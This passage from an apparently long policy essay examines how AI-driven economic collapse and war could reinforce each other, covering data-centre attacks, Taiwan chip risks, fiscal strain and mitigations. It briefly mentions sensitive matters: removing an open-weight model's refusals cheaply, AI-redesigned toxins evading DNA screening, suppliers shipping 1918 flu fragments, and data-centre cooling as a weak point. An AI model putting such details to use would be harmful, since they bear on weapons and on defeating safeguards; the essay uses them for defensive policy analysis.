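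A large data centre is also easy to disable. Its cooling equipment and generators usually stand outside, and destroying some of the chillers can shut down the whole site, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Kahn. The servers would survive such an attack, so the owner could restart them once new chillers arrived. This is one reason the number of buildings hit is a poor measure of economic damage.

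Large companies can bring advantages too. Amazon's Gulf customers could move to its other regions, which would have been impossible with a local company that had a single data centre. Concentration in one company is less dangerous if its sites are far apart and a failure in the software that controls one site doesn't spread to the others.

Taiwan is the most worrying case because no other place could replace its factories within a year. TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, but at the end of 2025 it sent many of them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy. Natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and in 2025 Taiwan had storage for only about 11 days' supply. A blockade could therefore stop chip production without damaging any factories, though the government could slow the decline in output by burning more coal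 and cutting power to homes.

### What a war over Taiwan might cost

Several research groups estimated the cost of a conflict over Taiwan before AI investment reached its present size. RAND's study of 2016 looked at a severe war between the United States and China in general, while the consultancy Rhodium Group, the Institute for Economics and Peace and Bloomberg Economics looked at Taiwan in particular:

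| Estimate | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2016 | A severe war between the United States and China lasts a year | GDP falls 25–35% in China and 5–10% in the United States |
| Rhodium Group, December 2022 | A blockade stops Taiwan's trade, with no sanctions or other knock-on effects | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk in a year |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, 2023 | China blockades Taiwan | $2.7 trillion in the first year, or 2.8% of world output |
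| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | A blockade cuts Taiwan off from world trade | About 5% of world output in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | China invades and the United States joins the war | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in the first year |

The blockade estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Most of Rhodium's figure, up to $1.6 trillion, is revenue that companies would lose for lack of chips. Lost revenue is larger than the fall in GDP because revenue includes the cost of materials. A carmaker that cannot finish a $30,000 car because it lacks a few chips loses $30,000 in sales, but it also stops buying steel. But Rhodium left out panic in financial markets and any sanctions on China, which could cost more than the missing chips.

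In Bloomberg's war scenario, GDP falls by 40% in Taiwan, 16.7% in China and 6.7% in the United States. The US loss is more than 1.5 times that of the 2007–09 recession, and the world loss meets the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe. But these are first-year losses, and they would not become a lasting collapse if trade resumed and TSMC's factories survived. None of these estimates covers a nuclear war, which would do far more damage than the chip shortage.

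### How much AI has raised the stakes

TSMC's sales roughly show how the world's dependence on the company has changed. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up about 41% of its revenue in 2022, slightly more than smartphones. By 2025 the share was about 58%, far more than smartphones. If TSMC had stopped production in 2022, the shortage would mainly have affected phones, laptops and ordinary servers. A stoppage in 2026 would also halt much of the construction of AI data centres.

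Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested about $150 billion in 2023, or 0.5% of US GDP, and not all of it was for AI. Citadel Securities put AI investment at about 2% of US GDP in early 2026. If a chip shortage stopped the additional investment, worth 1.5% of GDP, and half of that money would have been spent on imports, US output would fall by a further 0.75%. This would raise Bloomberg's estimate of the US loss from 6.7% to about 7.5%.

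That is a modest increase, but it leaves out share prices. Investors would have to cut their forecasts for nearly every AI company on the same day, and the losses could reach households, pension funds and lenders as they would in an AI investment bust. In a blockade, unlike an ordinary bust, data centres already in service would earn more as computing became scarce, so their owners could probably keep repaying loans they would otherwise default on.

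Companies that only use AI would feel the shortage more slowly than those that build it. Chips already installed in Virginia or Texas would keep working during a blockade of Taiwan, so existing services could continue while prices rose and new customers waited. The Gulf strikes, by contrast, stopped services within hours but did not harm the supply of new chips. A war that combined a blockade of Taiwan with attacks on data centres elsewhere would be far worse than either alone, because nobody could replace the destroyed machines.

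Since 2022, TSMC has expanded in the United States and Japan, and companies have become better at running AI on fewer chips, which reduces the danger. But these gains have been slow, and demand for AI chips has grown much faster than production outside Taiwan. The older estimates are therefore more likely to understate the economic damage than to exaggerate it, especially in the United States, though estimating by how much requires assumptions about how firms would cope.

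### From damaged data centres back to war

War damage could also lead to more war. As AI becomes more valuable to an economy and an army, its data centres become better targets. Losing them deepens a slump. Other governments might fear the same loss and attack first, while their own data centres still work.

There is clear evidence only for the first step. Responsible Statecraft reports that the IRGC published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, and Iran threatened Stargate UAE before it opened. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Fortune that local wars could spread as armies strike the remote data centres that control an enemy's drones. However, data centres did not cause the Iran war, and Iran was already firing at Gulf states because they hosted American troops.

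The second step did not happen on any visible scale in 2026, since most customers moved and Amazon's business grew. It would be more plausible in a country with most of its AI in one or two places and no friendly neighbour to host the rest.

The third step, a rush to attack, is a form of preventive war. A government that could lose half of its AI capacity in a morning might decide to strike first. But this would help only if it destroyed the missiles and drones that threatened the data centres, and Iran kept launching both after months of American and Israeli bombing. An attack would also invite the retaliation the government feared. A government is most tempted to strike first when its AI is valuable, concentrated and hard to defend, so the UAE's decision to disperse its campus could ease tensions in a crisis as well as protect the economy.

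### Does dependence on chips deter war?

Many people in Taiwan think the island's chip industry makes war less likely because each side would lose so much by fighting. They call the industry a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised in about 2000. China's factories need Taiwanese chips, and an invasion would probably end their supply, since captured plants would soon stop running. The United States and its allies need the chips too, which gives them a reason to defend the island.

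The estimates partly support this. In Bloomberg's scenario, China loses a larger share of its GDP than the United States. It would lose trade with its main customers as well as access to advanced chips, so war would be extremely expensive even if China learned to make every chip it needed.

The historical evidence that economic dependence prevents war is weaker. China did not invade Taiwan in the decades before TSMC existed either, so the long peace may owe more to the American navy and the difficulty of crossing the strait. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though the European Union was its largest customer for gas, and Moscow may have hoped that Europe needed the gas too badly to respond. Dependence can therefore embolden an attacker that expects its victim's allies to stay out of the war.

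Chip production also deters only enemies who need the chips. Iran did not rely on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, so it lost very little by destroying them. US export controls on AI chips have pushed China some way towards the same position. If AI keeps growing in importance, those controls will leave China with much less to lose from a halt in chip production than the United States. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI might then see the loss of Taiwan's chip factories as a benefit of war, whereas in 2020 it would have been almost entirely a drawback.

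New chip factories in Arizona would limit the damage to the US economy from a war over Taiwan, but they would also give Washington one less reason to defend the island. Leaders in Beijing have claimed Taiwan since 1949, long before it made advanced chips, and could decide that taking it is worth a depression. Dependence on Taiwan's chips seems more likely to prevent a war that leaders can choose or avoid on economic grounds than one that starts with a collision at sea or a Taiwanese declaration of independence.

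## What AI capacity and government capacity would survive a collapse

A data centre needs electricity, working chips, people to repair it and money to pay for all of these. If an economic collapse took them away, AI might stop working before anyone could use it for war or terrorism. This is the strongest objection to the idea that the two dangers would make each other worse. It holds for the largest AI systems after a very destructive war, but is much weaker for small systems and for collapses that leave the machines intact.

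### How long a large data centre could keep running

Electricity would run out first. The largest AI data centre on record in November 2026, in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. When the grid fails, data centres usually switch to batteries and then to diesel generators. The industry's Tier certificate requires enough diesel for at least 12 hours, according to the European Data Centre Association's *Data Centres Fuel Storage* (2020), and Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) lists up to 48 hours.

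After that, the site depends on fuel deliveries. A data centre running 1,000 megawatts entirely on diesel would burn roughly 250,000 litres an hour, about eight tanker lorries' worth. Data Center Knowledge's *Diesel* (2012) describes how data centres on the US East Coast kept running on generators and priority fuel contracts after Superstorm Sandy. Those data centres were much smaller than today's AI sites, and the rest of the country could still send them fuel.

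The graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI would last for years. About 9% fail each year, according to the data scientist David Bader, quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025). At that rate, about 62% would still work after five years without replacements, and 39% after ten. Data in *SSH-Net* (2026) suggest slower losses. On the Titan supercomputer, 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs failed at least once over nearly seven years, though the true failure rate was somewhat higher because some were in service for only part of that time. GPUs at the top of each cabinet, where the air was warmest, failed more often, so a site that neglected its cooling would lose chips faster.

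Training a new model would become impossible sooner than running an existing one. A training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks, and one failure can interrupt all of them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) projects that large systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cope with failures. Someone who is only running an existing model can keep going with whatever chips still work and take parts from broken machines.

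Users also need a network connection to reach a data centre. Anchors, fishing nets and earthquakes damage undersea cables 150 to 200 times a year, so links between continents would decay within a few years if nobody paid for repair ships. Local networks can be durable, though. After Somalia's government fell in 1991, private companies there built some of the cheapest mobile phone services in Africa.

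Someone who bought a data centre cheaply from a bankrupt owner could run it for a small fraction of its original annual cost. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, but most of that is the purchase price of the equipment, spread over its life. Epoch's assumptions about electricity prices and use imply a power bill of only about $600 million a year, or 7% of the total.

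### Laptops and drones

An open-weight model on a single computer avoids most of these problems. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released one that runs on a laptop. The headline of *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) refers to someone using it in mid-air. A laptop draws perhaps 100 watts under heavy load, which a single solar panel can supply on a sunny day. The model needs no staff, and no company can cut off the user's access.

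These models are less capable than the largest ones, but the gap is fairly small. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models for the tests. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that small models could successfully answer 88.7% of a million real questions. Each of those questions needed only a single answer, but breaking into a bank's network can take hundreds of steps, and a small error rate at each step adds up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct itself completes 100 steps in a row only 37% of the time.

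A drone that follows a target by itself can use even simpler software. It needs a camera and a small chip, but no outside connection. Its batteries lose capacity within a few years, but an attack drone flies only once, so an armed group would usually run out of drones before the batteries went bad. An army that uses millions of drones a year needs factories and imported parts, while a terrorist group may need only twenty, which it could keep in a garage.

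Violence can also follow a collapse quickly, as it did within about four months in Albania. An AI system that wears out in five years would still work throughout a crisis of that length.

### Three kinds of collapse

If AI puts people out of work while total output rises, AI development can continue. Companies would have the money to build more data centres and train better models, and governments and armed forces could buy those models. The objection that a collapse would also destroy AI capacity fails in this case, because only the people who used to earn wages would suffer the collapse.

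A financial bust would mainly slow new development. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further building depends on outside money. If lenders withdrew, the existing machines would probably stay in use. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* compares this with the American railway bust of 1873, when about a third of railway companies went bankrupt, but the survivors bought their lines cheaply and ran trains on them for the next hundred years.

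The public would also keep models close to the best ever made. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed private ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A bust that stopped all training would leave that gap unchanged. It would also give defenders time to fix the weaknesses that existing models can exploit, which could make the bust safer than the boom before it, provided defenders could still pay their security staff.

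The objection is strongest for physical destruction. If a war destroyed power grids across the world, most large data centres would stop within days. Anything less would leave a lot of AI running. Epoch's database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so an attacker who destroyed them all would still leave more than half. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 33 countries with cloud data centres that contain AI chips. After a regional war, anyone with a satellite link could still rent AI from a country at peace.

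Survivors could also pool their remaining computers. Fortune (2025) cites a note from Yardeni Research on "distributed AI", which links unused chips in homes, offices and universities. This setup is slower than a data centre, but it can keep working when some machines fail. It needs a network, so it would be of little use where power and phones were out.

The table gives a rough judgement of which violent uses would remain possible, not how likely they would be:

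| Violent use | Mass job loss, rising output | Financial bust | Physical destruction across much of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and help with planning attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, on surviving computers, but propaganda reaches fewer people |
| Cyberattack | Yes, with steadily better models | Yes, with existing models | Limited, since many targets are offline |
| Military target selection | Yes, on a large scale | Yes, where armies can still pay for it | Small scale only |
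| Autonomous drones | Yes, in large numbers | Yes, from stocks and reduced production | Until stocks run out |
| Mass surveillance | Yes | Yes, where the system is already in place | Mostly no |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Advice survives, but few working laboratories do |

The kind of collapse that would look mildest in GDP figures therefore leaves behind the most dangerous AI. It also leaves the most for a government to tax.

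### When governments depend on wages

Taxes on labour bring in about half of all tax revenue in the European Union. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to EU budgets as AI takes over more tasks. In its main scenario, output grows by 12%, but government deficits rise by nearly 1% of output. Income moves from wages to profits, which governments tax less, while the public wants better health care and schools as countries get richer.

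In this mild scenario, AI takes over an extra 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, wages rise, and nobody becomes unemployed. If governments refused to expand services, deficits would fall by 1.5% of output. The results vary by country, and the increase in Slovakia and Greece is more than three times that in Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

Their budget equation gives a simple rule for the revenue lost when income shifts from workers to owners:

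Revenue lost = (tax rate on wages − tax rate on profits) × income shifted

Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers earn $60 and owners $40. The government taxes wages at 35% and profits at 20%, so it collects $29. If AI shifts $20 from wages to profits, the government collects $26, or $3 less. Paying the displaced workers half their old wages costs another $10, so its budget worsens by $13, or 13% of output.

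The government could close that gap by raising the tax on profits from 20% to about 42%, so mass unemployment need not bankrupt it. But the tax may be hard to collect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI is harder to tax than a factory robot because it is intangible and mobile, and firms build it into many different services. Bastani and colleagues also find that if foreigners own the capital, profits leave the country, and budgets can get worse even when public services stay the same size. India faces the same problem in Citrini's scenario.

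### Borrowing in 2008 and 2020

A government can also borrow until it has changed its taxes. In October 2008 the US Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and a few months later it passed a stimulus of about $800 billion. The deficit reached almost 10% of GDP in 2009 and about 15% in 2020, as Congress sent cheques to most households, raised unemployment benefits and made loans to small firms that most never had to repay.

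US government spending in 2020 is the best evidence that a government can protect people's incomes when they lose work. Unemployment jumped to almost 15% in April, its highest since the 1930s. Yet the poverty rate fell from about 12% in 2019 to 9% in 2020, by the Census Bureau measure that counts taxes and benefits. The government got money to people within weeks by using existing tax records and bank accounts.

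The $13 gap in the example is close to the US deficit of 2020, but it would recur every year. In 2020, most people expected the pandemic to end, and investors lent to the government at less than 1% interest for most of the year. Rates in December 2026 were much higher. Federal debt has grown from about 35% of GDP before the 2008 crisis to roughly 100%, so the United States has less room to borrow on that scale than it had then.

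Governments that investors distrust have had far fewer choices. Greece lost access to affordable loans in 2010 and had to cut pensions, wages and health spending during a slump that shrank its economy by a quarter. It kept holding elections and policing its territory with money lent by its European partners and the International Monetary Fund. A worldwide collapse might leave nobody to make such loans.

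### Public services when the money runs out

Deep depressions have damaged public services without destroying them. In the early 1930s, Chicago paid its teachers months late and sometimes in IOUs that many shops would not accept at full value. Thousands of American schools shortened their terms or closed. Even so, the US death rate fell during the worst years of the Depression, although suicides rose.

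Russia fared much worse in the 1990s. Male life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, as the economy shrank and the health system decayed. Researchers disagree about how much poverty, stress and alcohol each contributed. The state kept control of its nuclear missiles, which suggests that a government in severe trouble can protect a few things if it puts them first. Hospitals and ordinary policing may deteriorate as a result.

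Some people may even be better off without a government, if it was a bad one. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, recalled in an interview with Wismayer for *Humanity's Endgame* that maternal deaths dropped by 30% and extreme poverty by 20% in the decade after Somalia's dictatorship fell. He was quoting from memory, and there was a famine that the ten-year figures don't show, which killed more than 200,000 people in the first two years. Somalia's old government had also spent little on its people and bombed one of its own cities. Citizens of Denmark or Japan would lose pensions, hospitals and clean water, so we can learn very little from Somalia about what they could expect.

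### Would survivors rebuild?

Kemp argues that past collapses often helped ordinary people. By the end of the western Roman Empire, people in its lands were eight centimetres shorter than earlier trends would have predicted, and they grew taller after it fell. They no longer had to pay Roman taxes, and most could farm. The Black Death, which killed as much as half of Europe's population, eventually reduced inequality.

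Taller skeletons are weaker evidence of the benefits of collapse than they seem. When many people die or move away, only the survivors benefit from having more land each. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins points out that good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins became rare in much of western Europe after Rome fell, and potters in Britain stopped using the wheel for more than two centuries. According to Peace Magazine, Kemp's critics accuse him of unintentionally exaggerating both how bad governments were and how good collapses were.

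Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse than past ones. Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* reports his view that it would be global, because all countries now belong to one economic system. Few people in rich countries could return to farming, and today's farms depend on manufactured fertiliser and fuel. Rulers who fight to keep power now have nuclear weapons. He compares progress to climbing a ladder whose rungs disappear behind the climber, so a fall from higher up does more harm.

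These are good reasons to expect more deaths, but they do not show that recovery would fail. In Kemp's own history, states kept re-forming after they fell, usually with stronger bureaucracies. Modern recoveries have been fast. Japan's output roughly halved in 1945 but passed its wartime peak about a decade later. But Japan had American aid and a growing world economy to sell to, and survivors of a global collapse would have neither.

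Survivors would have much more knowledge than the people of Roman Britain. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models collapse and recovery using the share of knowledge, technology and resources that survives and the delay before rebuilding begins. It argues that people can improve both in advance, for example by storing manuals on farming, medicine and power generation. The Svalbard seed vault in Norway already holds more than a million seed samples.

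A rough calculation suggests that how much of an economy survives matters more than how soon rebuilding starts. If half survives, rebuilding starts after 20 years, and output then grows by 2% a year, recovery takes 55 years. If only a tenth survives, it takes about 136 years. Halving the delay shortens recovery by ten years, while doubling what survives shortens it by 35. In the projections to 2075, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, which is much faster than either of these estimates.

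AI models that run on laptops could also speed up recovery. An offline model could explain how to purify water or repair a generator to people who had lost their engineers. Its mistakes would be dangerous, as the novices in the biology trial found. The laptops would also wear out, so survivors would need to copy the useful information onto paper within a few years.

Fuel could be an obstacle to recovery. The philosopher William MacAskill has warned that earlier generations used up much of the easily reached coal, which could slow a second industrial revolution. But survivors would inherit dams, refined metal and a good understanding of solar panels, so the coal shortage is more likely to prolong recovery than to prevent it.

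### What would make a compound collapse permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by some chosen date does not prove that a collapse is permanent. Anyone who claims it is permanent has to explain why every realistic path to recovery would stay closed. They also note that recovery doesn't require rebuilding today's institutions, so a world of small farming republics that could still learn and trade would not count as a permanent loss.

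To prevent recovery, the collapse would have to reach everywhere. If New Zealand or Argentina kept its universities and factories, its people could trade with survivors elsewhere and eventually resettle the ruined areas. War destroys factories but rarely reaches every continent, and a depression that spreads through finance can reach nearly every country but leaves the factories standing.

Something would also have to repeatedly stop people from rebuilding. Suppose a new war or epidemic halves output every 40 years, and each time the survivors need 20 years before growth of 2% resumes. Output then falls by about a quarter in each cycle. A delayed danger, such as the sudden warming after climate engineering stops, could cause one of these losses. But the decline would continue only if the disasters stayed just as severe while the world became poorer, and poor countries cannot build many missiles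 or data centres.

People could also lose the ability to work together. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a society that still has equipment and experts but cannot get them where they are needed. Years of distrust and fabricated messages might leave a national government in this state, but they seem less likely to do so in every town for centuries, since neighbours can meet in person.

Permanent rule by a government with AI police is the route that depends least on physical destruction. Such a government would have to replace its chips every decade or so, which requires chip factories, reliable electricity and either skilled technicians or machines that can do their work. A permanent dictatorship is therefore more plausible after mass job loss with rising output than after a war that destroys the industry its AI depends on.

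## Measures that could break the links

Several steps would have to follow an economic collapse before it led to mass violence. Halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of that sequence, so governments can concentrate on the steps that are easiest to stop. Governments designed most of the available measures for older problems, such as drought, bank runs and nuclear accidents, and most of the evidence about these measures comes from those problems.

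### Income support and public work

From 2006, India promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year at the minimum wage, mostly on local projects such as ponds and roads. Before the scheme, violence tended to rise in districts where the monsoon was poor. Fetzer (2020) found in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* that this link disappeared once the scheme arrived.

The guarantee seems to have worked as insurance. According to Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* of the study, 1% less monsoon rain lowered farm output by 0.45% and raised participation in the scheme by 0.46%. Farm wages also stopped falling in dry years, which helped labourers who never joined.

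SabrangIndia reports that the study covered ten states with a history of Maoist insurgency. Khanna and Zimmermann's *Fighting Maoist violence with promises* found that violence increased at first under the same scheme. They suggest that villagers who benefited were more willing to inform on insurgents, which helped the police attack the insurgents.

Public work can support labourers through a drought, when they need help for only a season or two, but AI could take over an occupation permanently. Public work would then have to provide a permanent income, and many accountants would be unable or unwilling to do manual work such as digging ponds. Paying 10 million Americans $40,000 a year for more suitable work would cost $400 billion, a little over 1% of GDP, before subtracting the taxes they paid. The payments would also weaken a displacement spiral.

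Support has to grow quickly when people need it. In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the country's job guarantee with one that offers 125 days of work but fixes the central government's contribution to each state in advance. If a bad monsoon leaves more people needing work, a state may have to find the extra money itself.

Benefits also depend on computers that attackers can disable. In late 2026 hackers attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits. While the investigation was still under way, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

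### Stress tests and payments without computers

In its 2025 stress test, the US Federal Reserve estimated how 22 large banks would fare if a slump raised unemployment to 10% and halved share prices. All of them would have kept more capital than the required minimum. That unemployment rate is almost the same as in Citrini's scenario, and the fall in share prices is larger.

The result is less reassuring than it looks because an AI bust would cause losses in unusual places. A better test would assume that data-centre companies and software firms default together, and that well-paid office workers stop repaying their mortgages. It would also include the insurers and private credit funds that lend to these companies. The main drawback is that banks that do badly on the test must hold more capital and may therefore lend less.

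To prepare for cyberattacks, Aldasoro and colleagues recommend exercises in which attackers move much faster than before and break in through a software supplier that many banks share. They also want banks and other defenders to get new AI models before attackers do. Many US banks already store a separate copy of customers' account records every night in a vault that nobody can alter. If attackers had been changing records for weeks, engineers could restore the last correct copy, but they would still have to reconstruct every payment since then.

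People also need a way to buy food while the engineers work. Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as the target for letting customers buy food, medicine and fuel by card when the network is down. The shop stores the payment and collects it later, so someone has to bear the loss if the customer's account is empty.

In 1970, a strike by bank staff closed most of Ireland's banks for six months, but the economy kept growing. People wrote cheques to one another, and shopkeepers and publicans accepted and cashed them because they knew which customers were reliable. This would be harder in a modern city because few shopkeepers know their customers' finances, and in an AI-driven slump many formerly reliable customers would be short of money.

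### DNA orders and AI models

Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch usually has to buy synthetic DNA. Screening software compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Screening most orders costs little, but many suppliers do it voluntarily and some do it badly. In a 2024 test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology persuaded 36 of 38 suppliers to send them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus.

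AI can help disguise an order for dangerous DNA. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that screening software missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. After an update, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A requirement to screen orders that covers 90% of the market may stop an impulsive attacker, but a patient one could keep trying suppliers until one fails to check. During a collapse, governments could pay for a shared screening service so that checks continued when suppliers ran short of money.

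Developers can protect their unreleased models by limiting who can reach the files and how fast data can leave the network. Copying out a one-terabyte model at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days, long enough for someone to notice. A speed limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a hard drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model and concludes that protection against the most capable governments would take years and need government help.

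A developer that goes bankrupt could also stop guarding its files. Some countries make mining companies set aside money for cleanup before they dig. A similar rule could make AI developers pay in advance to have their files guarded or erased. Governments could also employ laid-off biologists and security engineers, as Western countries did with Soviet weapons scientists.

Safeguards are easier to maintain when a model runs only on a company's own computers. The company can refuse dangerous requests, block a customer and correct a weakness the next day. Once the model's files are public, the company can't do any of this for copies that other people run. In 2023, researchers removed the trained refusals from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200.

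A more durable approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, describes models trained without documents on dangerous biology. They resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge, and filtering the data added less than 1% to the computation required. But a user could still give such a model a dangerous document to explain. The method would also work poorly against hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it.

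Banning future open-weight models would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would also deny defensive tools to small firms and models that work offline to survivors of a collapse.

### Nuclear decisions, hotlines and autonomous weapons

In 2024, the US and Chinese presidents promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They give up almost nothing by keeping this promise, but no inspectors check whether they do.

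Little has followed. The UN General Assembly called for human control of nuclear decisions in 2025, without the support of the United States or Russia. By July 2026, Brookings was using *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) to prepare participants in a dialogue on AI for a growing split between the United States and China. Each of the two countries could still take useful steps on its own, such as not using the same AI model in all of its early-warning systems.

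Hotlines give leaders a chance to ask what is happening before they react. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. In May 2025 Indian and Pakistani officers used the hotline between their armies to agree on a ceasefire.

Hotlines between governments are inexpensive, but they only help if the other side answers. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Fake voices and videos make it more important to verify who is speaking, and a government may not know who has the authority to speak for it during an economic collapse.

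Countries disagree much more about autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans those that target people or have effects nobody can predict, and limits the rest. More than 150 countries supported a UN resolution on the subject in November 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Opponents of a treaty argue that the laws of war already apply and that some defences, such as those against missiles, must react faster than a person can.

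A treaty limiting autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Governments could more easily check a ban on large swarms or on mines that move by themselves. Armed groups would ignore the treaty, but it could still make drones harder for them to get if armies kept fewer in stock for deserters to sell.

### Spreading out data centres

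An attack does less economic damage if the work can move elsewhere. In the invented example of a country that relies heavily on AI, only half of the work could move, and the country lost 3.75% of a year's output. If 80% could move, the loss would fall to 1.5% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). Halving the length of the outage instead would reduce the loss to about 1.9%.

Moving that much work requires spare computers. Epoch AI estimates that a 1,000-megawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, so keeping a fifth of one idle would cost about $1.7 billion annually. Giving priority to hospitals, payments and food deliveries while customers who want AI-made videos wait is much cheaper. Companies can also keep some staff who know how to do essential work by hand.

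Britain plans to bring data centres under its cyber security rules for essential services. Operators would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for neglecting security, the Prime Minister's Office said. The rules would help protect data centres against hackers but not against missiles.

Spreading computers across many sites can also make secret models easier to steal, because each site that runs a model needs a copy of its files. A company that runs a model at 20 sites has 20 copies to guard. It could keep its most dangerous models at two or three heavily protected sites and spread out everything else.

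### Measures that affect several links

A measure is usually more valuable if it also works when the economy is healthy. The worked example with an expected loss of 0.91 illustrates this. In the table, each measure halves one input or, in the last row, halves the chance of violence both with and without a collapse:

| Measure | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Violence during a collapse is half as likely | 0.77 |
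| The joint disaster does half as much damage | 0.75 |
| A collapse is half as likely | 0.66 |
| Violence is half as likely at all times | 0.58 |

DNA screening and better cyber defences could reduce violence at any time, so they would be worth funding even if a collapse did not affect the risk. Income support mainly helps during a slump, but it both reduces unrest and makes a deep slump less likely. The ranking depends on the invented inputs and leaves out cost, so a cheap measure in the second row could easily be better value than an expensive one in the last.

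Kempkey and colleagues would prioritize the five variables that their pathways share, such as the quality of information and the time available for decisions. Hotlines and message authentication improve both, while other measures reduce one danger but increase another.

Surveillance can expose plots, but it also helps governments suppress protest. If a country of 50 million people has 100 plotters, an AI system that flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people. Police could not investigate all of them properly, but a government could use the flags to frighten its critics without a proper investigation. Screening DNA purchases is safer because it covers one narrow activity and reveals almost nothing about people's politics. If a government watches the public, courts need the power to stop it, but an economic collapse may weaken the courts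 too.

A race for military AI can deter an attack, but it can also leave less time to prevent an accidental war. Britain is pursuing both military strength and restraint. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in a UN speech in September 2026, while seeking global rules for AI. These aims are compatible if the partnership concentrates on defence against cyberattack and reliable warning systems, but not if it mainly helps armies choose targets faster.

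Slowing the development of AI would give workers time to find other jobs and defenders time to repair software. It would also delay medical and other benefits. A sudden pause could cause the investment bust that governments were trying to avoid, because lenders have financed data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

The effect of slowing AI on the risk of war depends on which countries slow down. In the preventive-war example, a country in a slump stays at peace if it expects a 50% chance of winning a later war, but attacks if it expects 40%. If it alone slowed its AI, its expected chance could fall from 50% to 40%, leading it to attack. If its rival slowed down equally, the balance would not change, but each government would need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

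### The US law on combined catastrophes

In 2022 Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Breaking Defense (2022) supported the bill, arguing that US agencies handled each catastrophic threat separately, with different priorities and budgets, and that nobody had assessed all the threats together. Congress passed it that December as part of a defence law.

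The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to report on global catastrophic risk within a year and then every ten years. The report must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Officials must consult more than a dozen agencies, including NASA and the Treasury.

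The department must also write a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, a duty that comes closer to planning for economic collapse and war together. The text published by FindLaw requires planners to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy with an armed or cyber conflict to help much. The law lists transport, communications, energy, health care and water as sectors that might fail, but not banking, so a plan could arrange food deliveries without a way to pay the drivers.

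In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which RAND carried out for the government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. They concluded that overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade. They identified four main factors in that risk: interactions among the hazards, technology, weak international coordination, and failures of human development that threaten social stability.

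Researchers found too little evidence to say how likely an AI catastrophe was, but expected AI to amplify existing dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Their suggestions for preventing one include human oversight of high-stakes decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety procedures are ready. They called response and recovery planning "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were so uncertain.

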